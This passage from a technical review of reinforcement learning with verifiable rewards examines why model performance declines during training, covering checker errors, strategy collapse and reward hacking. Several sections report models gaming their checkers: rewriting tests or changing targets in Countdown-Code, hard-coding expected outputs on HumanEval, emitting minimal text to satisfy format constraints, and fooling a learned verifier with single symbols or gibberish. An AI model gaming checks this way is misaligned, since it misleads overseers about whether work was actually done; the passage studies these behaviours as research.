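A comparison between two OLMo models is more informative about long training. OLMo 3.1 32B had the same kind of training as OLMo 3 32B but with more reinforcement learning, and the number of shortcuts rose from zero to 13. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign that continued optimisation reinforces exploitation. Their table also shows a much larger drop in accuracy under the strict check, from 99% to 81% on the easiest 250 tasks and from 68% to 60% on the next 250. That is about 65 fewer solved tasks, but OLMo 3.1 used the shortcut on only three of those 500, so something else must have caused most of the decline.

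### When the shortcut replaces correct answers

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which both a plateau and a fall occur. The model has to combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another that contains the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the problem, rewriting the test so that it always passes, or changing the target. The researchers computed the true score from the original numbers and target, and never used it in training.

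Eight open models were first trained directly with GRPO. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and their true scores levelled off when they did. In one example, the 3-billion-parameter model had to reach 57 with the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. It failed, changed the target to 175, and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. The other six models improved at the actual task, although they could have used the same loophole.

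The team then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by tampering. Cheating was close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but within 100 steps several models were cheating, and the true scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had dropped. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems. When the team removed the tampered solutions from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the true score rose to about 0.78. The same flawed checker could therefore lead to steady improvement or severe decline, depending on about 190 fine-tuning examples.

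This fits Moya and colleagues' emphasis on the starting policy, but cheating grew from a far lower level than their simplest case would allow. A likely reason is that the average hides large differences between questions. On a problem the policy cannot solve, cheating is the only way to earn a reward, so even rare attempts make up nearly all of the accepted answers. Training then reinforces cheating on those problems, and because the parameters are shared, the habit can spread to problems the policy used to solve. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. In a published example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tries several combinations, finds none that works, and only then decides to override the test.

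The habit also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. They used GPT-5 nano to identify programs that passed the visible tests by copying the expected outputs or returning a fixed value. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated in this way rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-5 nano agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an increase this large is unlikely to be an error. Exploitation learned during training could therefore lower a held-out score, even on questions with a sound grader. However, Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after fine-tuning on the tampered solutions.

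### Rules that check only part of the task

In instruction following, exploiting the checker takes much less ingenuity. A typical training prompt combines a request with a constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format, but the program does not check the quality of the answer. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured both constraint compliance and answer quality on a benchmark called IFBench. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality when it had only the request. When the answer also had to contain exactly five numbers, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which satisfied the checker but scored 2.00.

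The researchers looked for the same problem in released models by comparing three matched pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after the RLVR stage. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. That stage also trained the models on other kinds of tasks, so the comparison cannot show that the constraint checks were responsible.

Yoon and colleagues therefore trained their own models, using only the constraint checks as a reward, apart from a small KL penalty. They tested five configurations, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of prompts with satisfied constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality score fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in every configuration. In one case, a user asked what a piece of code does and added that no word should appear more than five times, and the trained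 model answered only "config".

Quality probably fell partly because the constraints are hard to combine with a good answer, since it fell most on prompts where the model had failed the constraint before training and passed it afterwards. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the untrained model had already satisfied the constraint, so the model lost some of its existing ability to satisfy constraints and write well at the same time.

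The quality scores come from another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was instructed to consider depth and creativity as well as accuracy. It may score short answers too low, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Still, the examples leave little doubt that much of the missing text was substantive. A stronger KL penalty preserved quality but prevented most of the gain in constraint satisfaction. When the penalty was strong enough to keep the same model's quality at its original 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. With the usual, much weaker penalty, it reached 41.4%, but quality fell to 2.16.

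A rule can also damage answers when it is only one part of the reward. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions in law and medicine. They rewarded the right option and penalised responses whose reasoning did not support the option chosen. Normally, a 7-billion-parameter model identified which options the reasoning endorsed. When they replaced this model with regular expressions, which match fixed text patterns, answer accuracy on the validation set fell by 11.4%. The responses became shorter and followed whatever format the patterns could recognise. Lin and colleagues do not say which run they compared this with, though it was presumably the one that used the 7-billion-parameter model. They also give no curve over time, so the result does not show that performance first rose and then fell.

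### How much an exact answer leaves to exploit

Each of these checks leaves out something important, whether the generality of a rule, the integrity of a test file or the content of an explanation. The main objection to the over-optimisation account is that mathematics training has no such gap. Khalifa and colleagues explain that they built a new task because, in mathematics, matching the answer is nearly the same as solving the problem, which they argue leaves no loophole to exploit.

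The objection is largely right when the checker looks for a short answer in a fixed place. If the checker compares the contents of a box with 77, the policy has to write 77 in the box, and it has no test to edit. It can still reach 77 through faulty reasoning, but a benchmark that grades only final answers will also count that as correct. Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer therefore cannot directly lower the held-out score, although it may leave the model less able to solve other problems.

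Multiple-choice questions make lucky answers much more likely, and training on such questions can make a model's reasoning less reliable. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on law questions, rewarding it only for choosing exactly the right options. Accuracy rose, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final choice also rose, from 7% to 31%. Even so, the share of answers that were both right and consistent with the reasoning increased from 28.5% to 45.0%.

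Not every loophole leads to growing exploitation. A code checker that runs only the visible tests, or that accepts printed output as evidence, can reward code that does not work (*Before the Model Learns the Bug*, 2026). In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured what happens when a model trains on weak tests that are in real use. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection, which has about three tests per task. A second copy was rewarded using a newer set with about a hundred tests per task. Zhang used the newer tests to grade both copies on held-out tasks.

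The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and close to half of the suspect programs they accepted had real bugs. But the copy trained on weak tests was only 0.20 points behind on the held-out tasks after 400 steps, averaged over five runs, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of wrongly accepted programs, q, was at its long-run level from the start and did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. In two other model families it stayed flat or declined. Without growth in q, the weak tests would not push correctness down.

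Zhang's results may differ from the earlier cases because the earlier shortcuts were more general. Rewriting the test works on every Countdown problem, and listing names works on every train task, so a policy rewarded for either can use it again. The wrong programs in Zhang's study looked like real attempts that happened to pass, and all 55 in the largest category were different from one another. A policy could learn little from them that would help it get another wrong program past the checker. Zhang's models were small and the runs fairly short, so larger models might still find a general shortcut.

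The rule in the Tencent experiment does allow general strategies, because it accepted the reference text anywhere in the answer. A policy could name several candidates and be rewarded if any of them was right. A list of the whole numbers from 0 to 99 contains only 190 digits, so it fits easily into 1,024 tokens, and it would match every one- or two-digit reference. A reference of 7 would also match 17 or the label of a seventh step. The rule would even accept a sentence that mentions the reference answer in order to reject it. Longer answers would have more chances to match by accident, so length alone could raise the reward. Since the grader read only the last line of each answer, none of these habits would have helped on the test questions, and any that displaced a clear final answer would have lowered the score.

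It is unknown whether the Tencent policy developed such habits, and there is some reason to doubt it. Listing candidate answers would not have worked for the many mathematics questions with long reference answers. The multi-subject score also fell first, even though many of its reference answers were phrases, which are harder to match by accident than numbers.

A stronger version of the argument is that a small loophole can become much more dangerous when the rule rejects most correct answers. Suppose that a policy answers 15% of questions correctly, but the rule accepts only a fifth of those answers because the others are worded differently. Accepted correct answers then make up 3% of the total. If another 3% of answers are wrong but happen to contain the reference text, q is already 50%, even though false acceptance is rare. Moya and colleagues note that the growth formula still applies,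 provided that c counts only the correct answers that the checker accepts.

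## The view that the checker stops recognising correct answers

Performance could also decline because the checker rejects correct answers, even if it never rewards a wrong one. The rule stays fixed during a run, but the policy's way of writing keeps changing. If its answers drift towards forms that the rule does not recognise, the checker rejects more of the correct ones, and training discourages responses that it should reinforce. Even if the rule was accurate when tested, it would then be scoring outputs that differ from those in the test, which is known as a distribution shift.

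Rule-based checkers reject many correct answers, but there is much less evidence that they reject a growing share of them as training goes on, or that these rejections make the model worse at the task itself.

### Why rules reject correct answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of equivalent answers that a rule treats as different. For a question about the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross, the reference answer was the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), and the model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is the same number. In another case, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°. A rule also cannot match "3 hours" with "180 minutes" unless someone has programmed the conversion. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) lists problems with several answers among the cases that Math-Verify, a widely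 used checker from the company Hugging Face, can misjudge.

Checkers reject many correct answers for trivial reasons. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two were the Math-Verify library with different settings, and they disagreed on about half of the answers. Under the default setting, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop after an expression could cause a rejection.

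However, Xin chose these rewrites, and models do not produce them all equally often. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin found that the choice of rule mattered much less for answers a model had written. Of about 200,000 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, exact string matching accepted 24.7%, and the most lenient of four rules accepted 26.3%. All four may still have rejected some of the same correct answers.

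### How many correct answers they reject

Huang and colleagues measured the rate for three checkers, using answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each checker accepted on four mathematics datasets and one general science dataset.

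| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

At least 98% of the answers that passed were right. The work's headline figure, that rules reject 14% of correct answers, is the mathematics average for the verl checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers reject 7% or 8% of correct answers on mathematics but about half on general science.

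Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, report that 38.5% of a rule-based checker's rejections were mistaken. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and collected 226,000 boxed answers that the checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these were correct, and a manual check of 200 confirmed all but one. The 38.5% looks far higher than the rates in the table because it is a share of rejections rather than of correct answers. If the checker accepted most of the other answers, out of about a million in all, it rejected roughly a tenth of the correct ones, which is in line with the table. The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

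Rules work best when the answer is a single number. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of their mathematics questions and 45.4% of their multi-subject questions had single-term numerical answers. For the rest, the Tencent rule accepted only the exact wording of the reference answer, so it probably rejected far more correct answers than these checkers do on mathematics. This fits with the multi-subject score declining first. But the mix of questions presumably stayed about the same throughout the run, so the mix alone cannot explain why performance rose before falling.

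### Whether the rate rises during training

Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify accepted, on average, 92% of the correct answers from two long-reasoning models, a smaller share than it accepted from weaker models. They attribute this to harder problems, which only the stronger models can solve and whose answers Math-Verify tends to misjudge. A policy could therefore have more of its correct answers rejected as it improves, even if it never changes its format. Its new successes would go unrewarded, but this would not obviously cause it to lose the abilities it already had.

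Xu and colleagues tracked false rejections while training two 7-billion-parameter models for 12 passes over 5,000 hard questions, using language models to regrade the answers. On average, false rejections made up about 20% of all answers. The cumulative share of questions with at least one false rejection reached 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for the other. They suggest that false rejections accumulate because the policy explores formats that the checker does not recognise. However, because this share is cumulative, it would rise even if the rate of false rejections were falling.

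Another of their measurements suggests that the problem eased. Early in training, the checker found no correct answers for 50% of questions, compared with 35% after regrading. The share of questions with mixed results, the ones GRPO learns from, was also lower under the checker than under regrading, but this gap narrowed later in training. The 20% is probably higher than in most runs, because the team selected questions with low pass rates, and a question can have a low pass rate because the checker keeps rejecting correct answers to it.

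Huang and colleagues came closest to testing this view directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Math-Verify as the only checker and, at each checkpoint, also had GPT-4o grade the answers to 1,000 training questions. If Math-Verify had been rejecting a growing share of correct answers, GPT-4o's score should have risen further and further above the Math-Verify reward, but the two stayed close. However, the training questions came from DeepScaleR, where Math-Verify already accepted 94% of correct answers, so this is a favourable case for Math-Verify.

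*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and finds that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers. It treats as a hypothesis the claim that checkers that compare an answer with a reference make more errors as training continues. The main evidence it cites for this claim comes from outside reinforcement learning and concerns a checker that works without reference answers.

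### What a rejection teaches the policy

Suppose a policy gives four correct answers to a question and the checker recognises the form of only one. The accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so the update pushes down the probability of three correct answers. But because the advantages in a group add up to zero, whatever the four answers have in common, including the mathematics, is pushed up about as much as down. The accepted answer differs from the others in its form, so the policy mainly learns the form. Once the policy uses that form most of the time, the checker can again distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

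The policy can still learn mathematics in the meantime when the group also contains wrong answers. If four of eight answers are correct and the checker again accepts only one of them, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The advantages sum to 1.51 for the four correct answers and −1.51 for the four wrong ones, compared with 4 and −4 under an accurate checker. The update still favours correct answers, but less than 40% as strongly.

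Gupta and Joshi give the general rule for checker errors that depend only on whether the answer is right. Before any division by the standard deviation, such errors multiply the training signal by one minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, this factor is positive unless the checker rejects every correct one.

A checker often misjudges several answers to the same question. Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between errors within groups of eight answers, although differences in question difficulty may explain part of this. When the checker rejects a whole group, training neither reinforces nor discourages the correct answers in it.

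Policies learn to avoid rejection. Gupta and Joshi mention one that began adding a box to its answers to satisfy Math-Verify, and Egashira and colleagues saw another stop using a common format after they had made the checker reject it. The reward therefore works against format drift, so false rejections can increase only if something else pushes the policy towards rejected formats more strongly than the reward pushes it away.

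### When format could still cause a decline

If the policy never answers certain questions in a form that the checker accepts, every reward on those questions is zero, so the policy stops learning from them and cannot discover the accepted form. This alone produces a plateau. Performance can decline if the checker also accepts an occasional wrong answer, because wrong answers then earn all of the reward on those questions.

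Training can also make a policy less accurate when the form the checker accepts more reliably goes with worse content. Suppose a policy has two styles. Its long, careful answers are right 80% of the time, but the checker accepts only half of the correct ones, so the average reward is 0.40. Its short answers are right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones, so the average reward is 0.54. If the policy starts with an even mix and ends up using only the short style, its accuracy falls from 70% to 60% while its reward rises from 0.47 to 0.54. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, even though the checker never accepts a wrong answer. Moya and colleagues' analysis does not cover this case because it leaves out false rejection.

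The decline can also be partly a measurement artefact, if the final grader requires answers in a different form from the training rule. A policy may learn to satisfy the rule and lose points with the grader while its mathematics stays the same. Graders differ enough for this to matter. Xin's four checkers accepted between zero and 75% of boxed answers, since not all of them are meant to extract an answer from a box.

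The Tencent experiment had such a mismatch, because the grader read only the last line of a response and the rule was not limited to it. A change of language is a less likely cause. The grader was instructed to ignore the language of an answer, so a switch to Chinese would have reduced the policy's reward but should not have lowered its test score.

### Answers cut off at the length limit

Longer reasoning often helps a policy solve problems, but it also brings responses closer to the token limit. When a response exceeds the limit, the program cuts it off, and the checker usually finds no answer to accept. *DAPO* reports that this penalises sound reasoning for being long, which adds noise to the reward and can seriously disrupt training. The paper tests leaving truncated responses out of the update, and also tests a penalty that increases gradually as a response approaches the limit.

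Truncation sometimes decreases during training. In *PAEC* (2026), which used a limit of 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of responses were cut off at first, but the share soon fell to a low level. In the *Solvent* run, truncation fell almost to zero and then rose again. DeepSeek's performance jumped after the team doubled the limit, which suggests that the old limit had been restricting the policy.

A second reward can lengthen responses faster than the checker's reward shortens them. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes a run with a reward that increased with length. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were too long, and performance was much worse. Many of these responses ended before the reasoning was complete, so the decline was real. It would be an artefact only if the policy could finish the same responses correctly under a longer limit.

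Some overlong responses would never reach an answer. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that, in instruction-tuned models, a growing share of overlong responses were endless repetition. In *MR. Judge* (2025), which trained a model to evaluate images and text, the accuracy score kept improving while the format score levelled off or fell, again because of repetition and endless reasoning. The checker is right to reject such responses, so if they make up more of the truncated responses later in training, the share of truncated responses that are wrongly rejected falls.

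This may be why leaving truncated answers out of the update has mixed results. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that leaving them out stabilised training under short length limits, but that penalising them worked better in the final stage, when the limit was 32,000 tokens. An answer that is still unfinished at that length is more likely to be a bad one.

### Mixed languages

The best-known change in a policy's writing during this kind of training is language mixing. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model combined English and Chinese in its reasoning, especially when the training questions came in several languages. DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

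In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) followed another model through training and found that it mixed languages more as training went on. Among answers to the same question, those that mixed languages tended to score higher, so GRPO reinforced them. The team also blocked English words while QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, answered Chinese questions. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell by 5.6 points, but it did better on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues found less mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no language reward, than in the final R1. This contradicts DeepSeek's account, but the difference may be because Li and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token.

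Language mixing is therefore a clear case of drift, but not of growing false rejection. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages mainly in their reasoning and usually give the final answer in the language of the question. A checker that processes only the final answer does not detect the change. The language-consistency reward is better evidence for the case of the two styles, because it shows that rewarding a particular form can reduce correctness, though the reduction at DeepSeek was small.

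### A model as the checker

A language model that can recognise equivalent answers seems the obvious replacement for rules that reject too many correct ones. Huang and colleagues first tried a hybrid, in which Math-Verify graded every answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model re-examined the ones it rejected. The model trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the rule alone and 41.0 before training. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer, but further training with the rule alone did not close the gap. On general science, where Math-Verify recognised only 47% of correct answers, training with a hybrid that used a different model led to a score of 45.0 on a graduate-level benchmark, compared with 41.4 with the rule alone.

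The policy also improved when trained with the rule, from 36.4 to 41.4, even though the rule had rejected more than half of the correct science answers in the earlier test. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they could hide a later decline, but the rule-based run on mathematics showed no collapse.

Xu and colleagues built a similar add-on, also called TinyV, from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5. Nearly all of that gain came from a benchmark the team had assembled from hard-to-check answers, where the score rose from 58.6 to 68.7. The average of the other three rose by only 0.2 points. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 1.6 points on those three. The rule-based checker graded all three, so it may have hidden some improvement by rejecting correct answers there as well. *Reasoning over mathematical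 objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model checker mattered most when the training answers were hard to verify.

A model checker can also be much easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognise correct answers better. Among answers that Math-Verify had rejected, it then recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 training steps with this improved checker, the reward it gave shot up while the score from GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. On general science, the best checkpoint scored 35.9, slightly below the untrained model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) suggests, based on one run per checker, that a model that accepts most correct programs can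 still provide poor rewards.

Su and colleagues found the opposite: performance improved steadily with the learned checker and declined with the rule. One reason is that their rule suited its questions much worse than Math-Verify suited DeepScaleR. On two further datasets of general reasoning questions, performance was also about ten points higher with the learned checker after 30,000 examples. The results also depended on which model was used as the checker. With an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, the policy reached only 58.8% on mathematics, compared with 62.7% with a 72-billion-parameter one. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter checker closed nearly all of that gap.

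Su and colleagues' fine-tuned checker may have resisted exploitation because it gave a direct verdict. The checker that failed for Huang and colleagues wrote out its reasoning first, and a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained with xVerify, which also gives direct verdicts, xVerify's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. Su and colleagues had also trained their checker on answers that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning, and they used a KL penalty, which Huang and colleagues did not.

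Some exploitation may also have gone unnoticed, because an answer that fooled the learned checker might also have fooled the grader it was trained to copy. Estimates of how easily that grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, can be fooled differ widely. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhao and colleagues got Qwen2.5-72B to accept an average of 66.8% of empty answers, which consisted of single symbols or stock opening phrases. Huang and colleagues tested similar tricks and found a rate of 1.2%.

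## The view that training narrows the model even when the reward is right

The first two explanations attribute the decline to the checker's errors. If the checker makes no errors, the trained reward equals true correctness on the training questions, and over-optimisation in the strict sense is impossible. On the third view, training can still damage the policy, because the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, not on how many different correct answers the policy can produce. Training tends to reduce that number. There is good evidence for this narrowing, but much weaker evidence that it later makes the policy less accurate.

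### Many policies earn the maximum reward

Suppose a question has two correct solutions. A policy earns an average reward of 1 whether it always gives the first, always gives the second, or alternates between them. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many policies maximize a yes-or-no reward, and that REINFORCE without a KL penalty has no basis for choosing among them.

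One natural choice is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. If the starting model gives one correct solution 40% of the time, another 10% and a wrong one 50%, the filtered model gives the two correct solutions 80% and 20% of the time. The filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model of any policy that is always correct.

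Training does not usually end there, because the policy samples its common solutions more often and so reinforces them more often. Suppose each solution in the same example has its own parameter and training follows the exact gradient of accuracy. When accuracy reaches 90%, the two correct solutions have probabilities of about 82% and 8%. At 99%, they have about 96% and 3%, so the less common solution is rarer than it was before training, even though it is always correct.

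In theory, a KL penalty should prevent this. With a coefficient of β, the best possible policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β) before rescaling, which preserves their proportions. As β shrinks, this policy approaches the filtered model. But a language model may be unable to represent that policy, and training then trades accuracy against β times the divergence. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy offsets one unit of KL divergence at Tencent's coefficient of 0.01, and ten units at DeepSeek's 0.001. The objective therefore favours a policy that has memorised a few correct answers if it is even slightly more accurate than any diverse policy the model can represent. By Dymetman's formula, a trainer aiming for 90% accuracy would need a β of 0.45 for a model that starts at 50%, and 0.23 for one that starts at 10%.

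Dymetman illustrates the problem with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first. The trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β was 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone when β was 0.1. In a variant where the policy could represent the filtered model, gradient ascent still led to collapse when β was small.

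Accuracy in this example rose to almost 100% even though the policy became as narrow as it could be, so the argument explains a loss of variety but not a decline in accuracy.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same gap in the objective. RLVR raises the total probability of correct answers but does not specify how the policy should divide that probability among them. The paper proposes dividing it equally, whereas the filtered model would divide it in the same proportions as the starting model.

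### Entropy, pass@k and pass@1

"Collapse" in this literature can mean a fall in entropy, a fall in pass@k while pass@1 rises, or a fall in pass@1 itself. Only the last matches the Tencent result.

Entropy has to fall somewhat if a policy stops giving wrong answers and does not find new correct ones. In the example with two correct solutions, entropy drops from 0.94 to 0.20 while accuracy rises from 50% to 99%. Low entropy therefore does not show that the policy has lost accuracy.

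A fall in pass@k hurts anyone who samples many answers and keeps the best. Yuan, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute it to "overtraining", which means continuing to train on a question after further updates can no longer add much to the measure of interest. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 95% of the time. It is practically certain to succeed at least once in 16 attempts, so more training on that question can hardly improve its pass@16. But a group of 16 samples will still contain at least one wrong answer 56% of the time, and each such group produces an update that can sharpen the policy further. Yuan and colleagues found that the later stages of standard training added little to pass@1 and mostly lowered pass@k for large k. They also found that training enables the model to solve new problems,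 but overtraining hides this gain.

This view fits the extended run described earlier, in which pass@8 on Python problems fell by almost half after most updates no longer carried any signal. It also gives a reason to stop training on solved questions. But if it were the full explanation, pass@1 should level off, and the Tencent curve fell by ten points.

Narrowing does not necessarily lower pass@1. If every update followed the exact gradient of accuracy in a small enough step, accuracy on the training questions could never fall, however narrow the policy became. Real updates use a few samples and finite steps, and GRPO's clipping and division by the standard deviation also change the direction of the update. Narrowing could make the resulting errors more harmful. If a bad update damages the only method the policy still uses, the policy has no alternative, and if all its answers then fail,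 their equal rewards give no signal for recovery. The policy could also do worse on test questions that need one of the lost methods. Both explanations are plausible, but showing that the policy narrowed is not enough to establish either.

### A rise and fall in code training

The sharpest decline under a yes-or-no reward appears in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a Meta paper on Qwen2.5 models trained on competitive programming problems. In a single 200-step run of the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and then fell to near zero.

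Lin then divided training into ten consecutive 20-step "campaigns" and compared each campaign's highest score with its final score. The average drop was 17.6 percentage points under REINFORCE and 16.5 under GRPO. KL penalties did not help. In a set of 50-step campaigns, the first campaign peaked at 100% in every case. It ended at 6% without a penalty, 7% with a coefficient of 0.05 and 0% with a coefficient that increased from one campaign to the next.

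Lin calls this "policy over-optimization" and suggests that training narrowed the policy around brittle patterns and overwrote its broader programming knowledge. Lin uses the term more loosely than Gao and colleagues do, because the score that fell was the one the policy was trained to raise. Optimising a reward too far would not lower that same reward, so the cause must be the updates or how the score was measured. Lin did not track the diversity of the programs during training, so the narrowing is an interpretation.

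Part of the drop is also a statistical artefact. The highest of 20 noisy scores will almost always exceed the last one, even if the model does not change. If the scores varied independently around a constant level with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, the highest would exceed the last by 17.6 points on average, which matches the drop for REINFORCE. On average, 78% of each drop occurred in a single step, which Lin describes as a cliff. Random variation between batches would also produce sudden drops, and at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ this explanation is at least as likely as a sudden loss of ability.

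Other figures in the study suggest that the variation was large. The first 50-step campaign without a KL penalty ended at 6%, and the second, which continued from it, began at 63%. Lin also restarted training from three checkpoints of the 200-step run. The one from step 150, described as collapsed, scored 41% on its first new step. Over the next 20 steps it averaged 24%, compared with 27% for the checkpoint from the peak and 31% for one in between. The final scores were 0%, 81% and 77% respectively, but the averages differ too little to suggest that the model at step 150 was much worse.

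Some decline is still likely. After ten campaigns of REINFORCE, five runs averaged 11.8% (confidence interval 5.2% to 18.3%), whereas the untrained model scored 25%. When Lin shortened each campaign to end soon after the expected peak and started the next from the best checkpoint, three runs averaged 22.2%. This suggests that the later steps did some harm, although the intervals overlap. GRPO reached 20.7% without these changes.

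Lin used REINFORCE without subtracting the group's average reward, so the update raised the probability of every correct answer even when all 16 were correct. These updates cancel out on average, because raising one answer's probability lowers the others'. But each update favours the answers the policy happened to sample, and over many steps this can narrow the policy by chance. GRPO does not have this weakness, yet its performance fell by about the same amount from peak to end, so the weakness was probably not the main cause of the decline.

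### The strategy-collapse theory

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue that training concentrates the model's probability on one strategy for each question, and that a model with too few strategies cannot stay accurate. They report that accuracy on AIME 2026 rose and then dropped abruptly under GRPO, DAPO, a variant called GSPO that clips whole answers instead of tokens, and GRPO with two kinds of divergence penalty.

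Their definition of a strategy depends on how answers affect one another during training. For each answer i, let U(i) be the gradient of its log-probability, the direction in which the parameters can move to raise it fastest. The coupling between two answers is

K(i, j) = U(i) · U(j)

If training reinforces answer j with advantage A and learning rate η, the log-probability of answer i changes by about η·A·K(i, j), where K(i, j) is the coupling between the two answers. Reinforcing one answer therefore makes positively coupled answers more likely and negatively coupled ones less likely. Two answers belong to the same strategy if they are positively coupled and respond almost identically to updates from all the others. The formal definition compares the set of answers that meet these conditions for each answer, so that every answer falls into exactly one strategy. As a check, the team had DeepSeek-V4-Pro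 label the solution methods in correct answers to a set of mathematics problems. Answers that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than answers that used different ones.

In the concentration theorem, each strategy's probability grows or shrinks in proportion to its current value and to the strategy's "fitness", which measures how much the updates from all the training questions favour it. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which small advantages compound. The theorem assumes small steps of plain gradient descent and accuracy that stays between 0 and 1. In far fewer steps than an answer has tokens, one strategy will, with high probability, hold nearly all of the probability for a given question. It then keeps its lead until about step 1/η, where η is the learning rate, or about a million steps at the team's rate.

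The capacity theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies, counted over the whole test set. For N questions and accuracy P, the minimum grows in proportion to

m · N^(P − γ)

where m is the smallest number of strategies that the starting model had for any question, and γ is the probability that a strategy for one question leads to the right answer to another. The proof rests on the idea that if every question has a different answer, a strategy that reaches the right answer also reveals which question it belongs to. A policy that solves many questions must therefore have many distinct strategies. Huang, Xu and Li conclude that training eventually reduces the number of strategies below this minimum and accuracy collapses.

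They also propose a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index. For G sampled answers, let v(i) be the gradient of answer i's log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores. The index is

‖Σ v(i)‖² / Σ ‖v(i)‖²

The index is about 1 if the gradients are unrelated and equals G if they are identical, so it rises as the answers become more alike. The team measured it on two models before training and set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above normal. In GRPO training, the index crossed the threshold early and rose sharply later, shortly before accuracy collapsed. A trainer who stopped at the first alarm might have missed much of the improvement.

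### Whether one strategy per question is enough

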